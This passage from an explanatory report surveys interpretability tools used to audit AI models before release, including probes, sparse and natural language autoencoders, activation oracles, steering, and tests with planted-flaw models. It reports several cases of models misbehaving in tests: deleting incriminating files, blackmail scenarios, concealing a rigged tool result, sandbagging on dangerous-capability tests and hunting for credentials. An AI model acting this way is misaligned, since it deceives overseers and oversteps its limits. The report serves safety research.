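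Goodfire has since used probe signals to train models. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the method, presented in November 2026, rewards models for reaching an answer in the right way. Goodfire had tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, a co-author, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read. However, a developer that used the method could no longer treat the same probe as independent evidence at release, because the training might remove the cheating or might only move it to where the probe does not detect it.

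### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can build a probe for a concept that they have not thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from the model's activations without any labels. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f₁ to fₙ, none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds the results to get a reconstruction, ĥ (leaving out a constant):

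ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature. Researchers choose λ, and a larger value gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. They keep each direction at length one because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the directions long and the strengths tiny.

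The toy model from the introduction shows why the penalty helps. Its cat pattern was (0.8, 0, 0.35) and its bread pattern (0, 0.6, 0.1), so a text about a cat stealing bread might give their sum, (0.8, 0.6, 0.45). A dictionary with one feature per neuron and a dictionary with a cat feature and a bread feature would both reproduce this perfectly. The first would use strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, giving a penalty of 1.85λ. The second would use strengths of about 0.87 and 0.61, giving a penalty of 1.48λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, whose features match the concepts.

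The features have no names, so a person or a language model labels each one after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, labels one of them "instances of the word 'probe'". The site also lists the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce. "Probe" ranks first, with a score of 3.85, but the list also includes "investigation", "inquiry" and "regulator", so the feature seems to concern official probes more than the word in general. It is active on 0.013% of tokens, or about one in 7,700. An inspector reading a transcript would see a list of such features and their strengths at each position, and would need to check the examples behind any label that mattered.

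Labels have often proved less exact than they looked. Astral Codex Ten's guide, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection. Features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Because of this instability, two inspectors using different dictionaries could disagree about what the same model contains.

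In release checks, sparse autoencoders are most useful when searching for problems, such as concealment, that nobody has defined precisely enough to build a probe. A feature related to deception that is active while an agent reports its work would be a reason to investigate further. Finding no such feature active would mean little, because the autoencoder may not have learned one. In one audit of a model with a planted motive, the features revealed individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

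### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder starts from three copies of the same model:

- The target is the model under inspection, and its weights stay fixed.
- The verbaliser receives one activation from the target and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token in that prompt.
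- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps just the layers up to the one that the activation came from.

As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the reconstructor's internal state after it reads a description is not the activation that the researchers want. A learned linear conversion then turns that state into the activation.

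The verbaliser and reconstructor train together to minimise the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the verbaliser's description of activation h and R(V(h)) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. In each round, the verbaliser describes a batch of activations and the reconstructor tries to recover them. Training then adjusts the reconstructor directly towards the right answers. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the smaller the reconstruction error, so descriptions that allow a better copy become more likely.

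When the researchers started from plain copies of the target, the verbaliser produced nonsense because it had never received an activation as input. So before the joint training, they trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed what a language model would need to represent at the end of each one to predict the next words.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8, so even the best of these autoencoders missed about a fifth of the variance.

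The method can suggest explanations that researchers would not have thought to test with a probe. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. Once, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and the method's descriptions referred to Russian even at positions before that word. Cases like this led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They then found such examples in the data.

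The method could also be used to look for concealment. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. References to deception appeared only at the position where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An inspector could examine suspected reward hacking in the same way, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, where the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

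### Test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

The results most relevant to release checks concern evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. For each transcript, they chose 50 random positions in the model's response and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 186 descriptions and agreed with it 97% of the time.

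Measured awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Spoken awareness exceeded 5% in only one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports measured awareness of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate for real conversations on claude.ai was below 1%.

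The 5% threshold is only just above the 4% rate in the control, where the method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions by Anthropic staff. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The results of 16% and 26% are therefore more convincing than a count of evaluations above 5%.

The method flags a transcript if even one of 50 descriptions mentions a test. False flags are probably much rarer than 1% per description, because an independent 1% chance for each would lead the method to flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts, and the rates in real use are low. The rule still makes the percentages hard to interpret. The researchers warn that a measured rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the figures to compare tests or conditions.

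On SWE-bench Verified, some descriptions named the benchmark. A model can recognise a familiar set of coding problems without suspecting that someone is checking its honesty, and that suspicion is a much greater threat to an alignment test than recognising the problems.

The method can miss awareness that is plain in the text, which is a serious weakness. In the blackmail scenario, it measured less awareness than the model expressed in its responses. These ran to thousands of tokens, so 50 random positions could easily miss the short passage in which the model voiced its suspicion. But the researchers found that even positions right next to that passage had descriptions with no sign of awareness.

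Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, they turned a bare chemistry question into a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. It also rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. Together with the gap between tests and real use, this is good evidence that the method detects something related to test recognition.

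Instead of reading the model's internal states, an inspector could ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on the answer. The model might notice clues on rereading that it had missed at the time, and a deceptive model might lie. Both objections are reasonable, but asking takes almost no effort, so a release check could include the question as a comparison.

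### Why a fluent description can be wrong

The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. A false detail can survive if it does little harm to the reconstruction or points the reconstructor in roughly the right direction. For example, one description of the activations on a short poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and that their rate stayed about the same throughout training.

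The verbaliser's claims about general themes were more often true than its specific claims. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, it might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several positions were also more often true than those that appeared once. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods. This is sensible, but the researchers found these patterns in claims about the input text, which anyone can check. They could not check whether the patterns also hold for claims about what a model intends or believes.

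The warm start may also bias the output. Claude wrote the first summaries by imagining what another model would represent. Their style of short paragraphs with bold headings persisted through the later training, and some of Claude's assumptions about how models work may have persisted too.

A good reconstruction does not prove that the description is good. A description can identify an activation without describing it well, just as a library's shelf number identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system built by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the retrieval result mainly as a sign that the training was working, rather than as evidence that the descriptions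 were good.

The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would not notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the original reconstructor with those from an independently trained one. If only the original reconstructor could recover the activation, an inspector would have reason to doubt the description.

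An impressive description might also come from text inversion, in which the verbaliser recovers the words that the target was reading and works out what a model would probably make of them. A description such as "this looks like a safety test" could reflect the verbaliser's own judgement of the scenario. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed some copying of the input, although the descriptions are too short to reproduce a long text in full. They acknowledge that the verbaliser could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activation. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this, because it only computes a weighted sum.

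Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, so an autoencoder built for an earlier version may not suit the final one. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested four models and found that an autoencoder could be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model, which is discouraging for frontier models, though it is a single case. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fine-tuned models had learned to conceal a word, and reused verbalisers named it at 14% to 27% of positions. That rate is useful if the inspector reads many positions, but the word would be easy to miss in a small sample.

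### Activation oracles

An activation oracle lets the inspector ask a question directly, whereas a natural language autoencoder might produce 50 descriptions that don't address it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model to accept activations from another model along with a question in plain English, such as whether a statement is true. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. At that position, the method scales the activation to the same length as the oracle's own internal state and adds the two together.

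The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations. None used activations from a fine-tuned model, but the oracles could still reveal some of what other models had learned from fine-tuning. When a model had been trained to hint at a secret word but never say it, the oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals.

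Before a release, an inspector could ask an oracle whether the target represents its situation as a test, or a report to the user as false. But these questions suggest an answer, so a "yes" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes of wording shifted the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up rationale about memorable brand names. The training method was minimal, so better oracles may be more reliable.

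Text inversion is also a problem for activation oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that alone, which makes its accuracy hard to evaluate. The most informative questions are therefore those that a reader of the transcript could not answer, because on other questions an oracle adds little to a monitor that reads the text.

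### Presence and cause

All these methods show, at best, that a model's activations contain information about a concept. They do not show that the information affected what the model did. The toy probe makes the difference exact. Its direction was w = (0.8, 0, −0.4), and it gave the activation (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) a score of 0.28. Adding w to that activation gives (1.5, 0.5, −0.1) and raises the score to 1.08. Now take the neuron from the introduction, whose weights were (1, 0.5, 2). Its value before and after the change is

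0.7 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.55

1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.55

The probe score has almost quadrupled, but the neuron has not changed. If no later computation depended on the direction, the model would behave the same however high the probe score rose.

A real model can represent a concept without acting on it. This can happen because the concept is in the input. Both of the staff coding sessions that the Opus 4.6 study flagged were conversations about designing evaluations, so the activations could represent evaluations without representing the session itself as one. The concept may also appear too late to explain the behaviour, as the references to deception did in the arithmetic case. Or a third factor may produce both the signal and the behaviour. Difficult coding tasks, for example, might look more like tests and also make a model more likely to cheat, so a probe for test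 awareness could predict cheating even if test awareness caused none of it.

Barez and colleagues trace this problem to the probing research of 2016 to 2019, which found a great deal of information in models' activations. They urge care about what the presence of that information can prove. Some researchers now include causation in their definitions. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader prefers. To measure it, the company changes those beliefs by fine-tuning copies of a model on documents that present a chosen claim as true.

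An experiment with Opus 4.6 shows a limit of reading a model's activations without changing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model for a random odd number, but included a formula in its system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. It always gave an odd number when the formula was removed, which showed that the prompt affected the answer. The model's activations contained the information that even numbers would be rewarded, but reading them could not show whether this representation affected the answer. To show that it did, the researchers steered it from reward towards penalty, which produced more odd numbers. The behaviour was fragile and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface, so it is weak evidence of how often Opus 4.6 seeks reward in ordinary use.

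How much this gap matters depends on what the inspector wants to know. An inspector who wants to conclude that a model behaved well because it recognised a test needs evidence that the recognition caused the behaviour. But to establish that an agent had registered a prohibition before breaking it, the inspector may need only reliable evidence that the prohibition was present in the agent's activations at the time, even if it had no influence on what the agent did.

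## Altering a model's internals to test its behaviour

An inspector can test whether a representation affects a model's behaviour by changing the representation and repeating the behavioural test. If a model behaves well partly because it represents its situation as a test, it should behave worse when the inspector weakens that representation. Anthropic has run this experiment on several Claude models before release, and misbehaviour usually rose modestly. Tests of dangerous capabilities may understate what a model can do, so the most useful change there is further training, either to bring out a hidden skill or to stop the model refusing.

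### Adding and removing a direction

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. The inspector chooses a direction v, often found in the same way as a probe's, and replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. In the toy model with three neurons, the test-awareness direction was (0.8, 0, −0.4), and the activation from a safety test was (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). With α = −0.5, the new activation is

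(0.7, 0.5, 0.3) − 0.5 × (0.8, 0, −0.4) = (0.3, 0.5, 0.5)

The probe score falls from 0.28 to −0.12, which is on the "not a test" side. Later layers compute from the altered numbers, and the inspector observes how the model then behaves.

Steering moves every activation by the same amount, even where the concept was absent. An inspector can instead remove whatever amount of the direction is there, by projection:

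h′ = h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

In the example, h·v is 0.44 and v·v is 0.8, so the fraction is 0.55. Subtracting 0.55 times v leaves (0.26, 0.5, 0.52), which has no component along v. Projection doesn't require choosing α, but it gives every activation the same probe score (here −0.16), whether the activation comes from an exam or a chat. Anthropic's experiments on evaluation awareness used the first formula with a negative α.

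The strength of the push matters. With α = −1, the toy score would be −0.52, lower than the average of −0.40 for ordinary prompts, so the model would be in a state that might never occur in real use. In a real model, a weak push changes nothing and a strong one garbles the text. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic scaled its vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of an activation in the model's middle layer. It then used a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest that kept strange outputs negligible.

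The inspector must also choose a layer. The concept may not have formed yet in early layers, and by the last few layers the model's output may be largely fixed. The inspector can instead compute a direction for every layer and scale them all by the same factor, as Anthropic did for these two models. With a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the inspector has less choice, because the feature's direction belongs to the layer on which researchers trained the autoencoder.

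Changing a model's activations strongly enough in any direction might make it misbehave, so inspectors repeat the experiment with random or irrelevant directions of similar strength. If these raise misbehaviour as much as the awareness direction does, the increase is not evidence about awareness. Anthropic has done this with random autoencoder features and with differences between pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

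### Suppressing evaluation awareness before release

The clearest figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing the model as being tested and one describing it as having a conversation. The researchers suppressed these directions while the model worked through 100 honeypots, which are artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

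Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios and said it was being tested in over 80% of them. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it say so less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% for the most effective directions, and to 1–5% or not at all for most of the others. Steering with ten random features produced no misaligned actions. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

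In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students, and a compliance scan was about to expose this. The model normally refused to delete the incriminating files. With the testing-versus-conversation direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them. Its normal response had not mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which was unusual for this kind of misbehaviour, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have impaired its reasoning.

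The effect is probably real, but the maximum of 8–9% is an uncertain estimate of its size. Eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and the highest of 14 results tends to be an overestimate. The researchers also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible without badly degrading the output. The random features matched the ten autoencoder features in length but may not have matched the four prompt-based directions, so they are a less exact control for those directions.

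The size of the effect also depended heavily on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always said it was being tested and never misbehaved, but suppression raised its rate of misaligned actions to a few per cent. In a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero under suppression. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases its rate of misaligned actions under steering exceeded that of Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained part of the model's improvement during training and that the rest was genuine. It added that the effect did not require strategic deception, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

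Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, mainly in automated audits, where one AI model puts the target through many scenarios and the results are scored for misbehaviour. The Opus 4.6 system card reports the work on that model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers a similar experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Directions suppressed | Change in misbehaviour | Control directions |
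|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | From 0% to at most 8–9% in 100 honeypots | No misaligned actions |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 | Moderate increase in audits, from one direction; near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime | Much smaller effects in audits |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | Moderate increase in audits, from all three directions | Smaller or non-significant effects |

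In both later models, the largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Mythos Preview became only slightly more deceptive, and no steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with its awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

Anthropic offered two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model might be more likely to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggested. Or checking for a test might be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same with real users and the tests would be accurate. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and only the first is a reason to distrust the original test results. To decide between them, testers would need to know whether similar requests from real users produce the same internal signs of suspicion.

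METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, was less reassured. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment and recommended a deeper investigation.

### When the intervention itself causes the effect

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a later experiment that used suppression at a strength of 0.01, a tenth of the earlier setting. It covered 200 audit scenarios, chosen because the model was especially likely to mention being tested in them. Suppressing one direction, built from descriptions of agents that behave differently when nobody is watching, clearly reduced talk of tests and increased misbehaviour. The control directions did not consistently change how often the model mentioned tests, but they had effects on misbehaviour of "comparable or smaller magnitude". The direction therefore does seem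 to affect awareness, but the evidence linking it to the extra misbehaviour is weaker than in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

Random controls detect general damage, but not whether a direction represents a second concept along with the intended one. Anthropic cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that the testing-versus-conversation direction, which produced the main effect in Opus 4.6, may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. Anthropic's internal experiments support this. A friendlier model might help with more harmful requests even if its beliefs about being tested had not changed, and comparing against a vector made from sentences about trains would not reveal this. Comparing several awareness directions built from different prompts is a better safeguard.

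Changing a feature's strength can also have the opposite of the expected effect. An early version of Mythos Preview was asked to sign and submit some code but lacked the necessary credentials, so it began searching the computer's memory for them. Anthropic identified a feature for "unsafe and risky code". Suppressing it stopped the search because the model no longer considered that approach, but strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other cases, a moderate change increased the bad behaviour and a larger one reduced it. An inspector who tried only one strength could draw the wrong conclusion about what the feature does.

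Altering directions with no obvious connection to safety can also affect how safely a model behaves. When the researchers strengthened representations of peacefulness or relaxation, Mythos Preview deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening representations of frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Some apparent effects of test awareness could have the same cause, if suppressing that awareness merely makes the model deliberate less.

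Steering may also fail to fully suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, steering almost entirely stopped Opus 4.6 from voicing this awareness. But when Anthropic used an activation oracle to interpret the model's activations at 50 random positions in each response, signs of unspoken awareness were still fairly common. The model's good behaviour under steering is therefore weak evidence of how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

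Steering can put a model into unnatural states, so it helps to check whether the same representations also matter in ordinary runs. Anthropic tested whether four of the awareness features predicted behaviour in 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that awareness affects normal behaviour, but it suggests the features account for only a small part of the variation.

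Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed as training continued, so a steering result from an early version may not apply to the model that customers receive. A developer would need to repeat at least the main experiment on the final version before using the result to decide on release.

The most recent releases make such evidence more important. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers, using tools that read the model's activations, judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because awareness may make a model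 either more or less cautious. A suppression experiment with good controls is one of the few ways to estimate this change, although the Mythos 5 results suggest the estimate could be rough.

### Training a model to reveal its abilities

Steering works best for questions about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. For biological or cyber offence, a developer first needs to know how capable the model is. Further training, which changes the model's weights, can help distinguish a lack of skill from refusal, low effort or sandbagging.

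Refusals are the simplest problem. Anthropic trains a "helpful-only" variant of each major model that no longer tends to refuse harmful requests, and uses it in many of its dangerous-capability tests. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for tasks on which later training versions did worse than earlier ones, a possible sign of sandbagging. Eight of about 200 tasks met its criteria. On three of them, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the normal model scored poorly because it refused. The helpful-only variant did not refuse and scored highly, so testing the normal model alone would have underestimated its knowledge.

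Such a variant can also bring a model closer to a policy threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only variant scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for its scores to distinguish strong models and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that its helpful-only variant scored slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same test.

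A developer has to change the weights to make a helpful-only variant, but a tester needs only ordinary queries to use it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes helpful-only models under black-box access. An outside biology expert could learn a lot from one without seeing any activations.

A helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse, may still hold back effort. Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5, and researchers reviewed the nine it flagged. In two of them, the helpful-only variant was working on a task about evading DNA-order screening and wrote in its reasoning that it intended not to optimise the evasion too hard. In six others, it considered refusing but decided to make a proper attempt. Anthropic saw no clear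 loss of quality and judged that this tendency was unlikely to have changed its conclusions much, partly because some of its most important biology tests involve harmless tasks. But training had only partly removed the reluctance, so a developer should not treat a helpful-only score as the model's maximum.

Fine-tuning on the task itself, as Hubinger proposed, is a stronger method. The best evidence that it exposes hidden ability comes from models that researchers have trained to hide it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to restore the full ability. It could also unlock other skills hidden behind different passwords. When testers had no demonstrations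 and could only score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

The password-locked models had learned a simple rule about when to perform badly. A model that could recognise what testers were trying to do might be harder to unlock, especially if it used exploration hacking.

Testers must also decide whether fine-tuning has revealed a skill or taught one. Suppose a model's score on a set of laboratory problems rises from 30% to 70% after training on ten solutions. Ten examples could hardly teach that much biology, so the model probably had the knowledge already. The same rise after training on 100,000 solutions would be ambiguous. Testers can reduce the doubt by using little data and giving the same training to a similar model that they have no reason to suspect. The distinction may hardly matter if outsiders will be able to fine-tune the released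 model, because what they could teach it is part of the risk.

Developers do not always fine-tune a model for the task being tested. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and under realistic conditions it succeeded about 4–5% of the time. The helpful-only variant did slightly worse. Anthropic took this as evidence that prompting alone could not bring out much more, but said that fine-tuning, which it had not tried, might. It gave this as one reason for having only moderate confidence that the model could not evade its monitoring.

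### Internal tests for sandbagging

An inspector can also look for sandbagging by suppressing its possible causes. If a model fails biology questions because it recognises a dangerous-capability test, weakening that recognition should raise its score. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.6 on the laboratory-protocol and gene-cloning parts of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology. The researchers suppressed directions for evaluation awareness and, separately, for refusal. Neither change significantly affected accuracy.

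This is mild evidence against sandbagging on those questions. Steering can damage performance, and a small loss of skill could cancel out a small gain from greater effort. Some awareness may also have remained, as it did in the blackmail test. LAB-Bench was also separate from the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's safety policy requires. A clear rise in accuracy would have been much more informative than the flat result, because disrupting a model rarely improves its performance in biology.

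In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning by adding random noise to a model's weights and repeating the test. A model that is not sandbagging tends to get steadily worse as the noise increases, but a sandbagging model may improve at first if the noise disrupts the underperformance before it disrupts the skill. The inspector does not need correct solutions for training or a theory of why the model is underperforming. If the score never rises, the model may still be sandbagging in a way that the noise does not disrupt.

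Anthropic's routine check relies more on text. For Mythos Preview, another model graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate error, and researchers reviewed 20 cases. They classed one as possible sandbagging. The model had gained access to the answers for a prediction task and could have submitted a nearly perfect result. It still cheated, but chose a less accurate result because perfection would look suspicious. The researchers could recognise the motive only because the model had written it down. In its work on Opus 4.6, Anthropic admitted that an assessment based on changes in scores during training could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions.

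### What activations cannot show about capability

Inspectors cannot tell from a model's activations how likely it is to succeed at a task it has not attempted. A probe might show that the model represents a question as dangerous virology, or its own answer as false, but neither finding shows whether its laboratory plan would work. Success at cyber offence is just as hard to infer, because an attack can involve hundreds of steps, and the outcome depends on the tools available, the target's defences and how well the model recovers from mistakes.

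Testers also cannot use activations to establish an upper limit on a model's ability, because the absence of a feature proves little. No one can yet predict from a model's internals how much a few hundred training examples or better tools would improve its performance. Testers have to supply the training or tools and measure the result.

Weapons risk often depends on how much a model would help a person, which depends on the person as well. Anthropic's biological assessment of Mythos Preview included work by expert testers and trials in which people carried out tasks with the model's help. Reading activations cannot replace that work, but it can show which low scores should be checked. If a probe for deliberate error gave high scores on questions the model got wrong, the testers would have good reason to fine-tune the model and rerun the test.

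## Testing whether an inspection method works

A high score from a probe for deliberate error means little until someone has measured how often the probe misses models that fail on purpose and how often it flags models that don't. Researchers can't measure these error rates on released models, because nobody knows for certain which of them are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Instead, researchers usually train a hidden fault into a model, give the model to people or AI agents who don't know what the fault is, and count how often they find it. Access to the model's internals has helped investigators in some of these tests, but in others it has made no difference or worsened their results, and good behavioural tools have sometimes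 worked better.

### Building models with known flaws

Researchers often call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, by analogy with the mice in which biologists recreate a disease. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) described such models as test cases for safety arguments. A developer that argues its checks would catch a dangerous model can try them on a model it has made dangerous.

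*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a large set of 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned from sample conversations that displayed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it. Many confessed when asked, which made them too easy to catch, so the researchers trained them not to. A weaker version of this training used only examples of good concealment, while a stronger version also penalised confessions. The set has one model for each combination of behaviour, training source and version of the concealment training. The researchers then checked that every model still showed its behaviour more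 strongly than the original Llama did.

Organisers measure how much internal access helps by comparing auditors who have it with auditors who have the same amount of time but only behavioural tools. They should also include sound models so that they can measure the false alarm rate (the share of sound models that a method flags) as well as the detection rate (the share of faulty models that it flags).

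### Finding a hidden motive

Sheshadri and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained on invented research documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and another was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Auditors had to work out that the motive behind the odd behaviours was to please the reward model.

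Three successes out of four don't show how much internal access helped. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes on this task relied heavily on access to the training data. In previous experiments, automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a search tool for incriminating text.

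In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to separate the two. They had an AI agent audit the same model, and they trained their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, on generic data without the invented documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it did not know about the earlier exercise. Anthropic reports that the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found the behaviour described as a known bias of reward models.

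This is good evidence that internals can reveal something that behavioural tools miss, but the gain was narrow. The agent still failed in at least 85% of runs, and the autoencoder did not help it find significantly more of the individual quirks. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. When the agent could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, but no later data, it often found them almost immediately, and the descriptions were close to a distraction.

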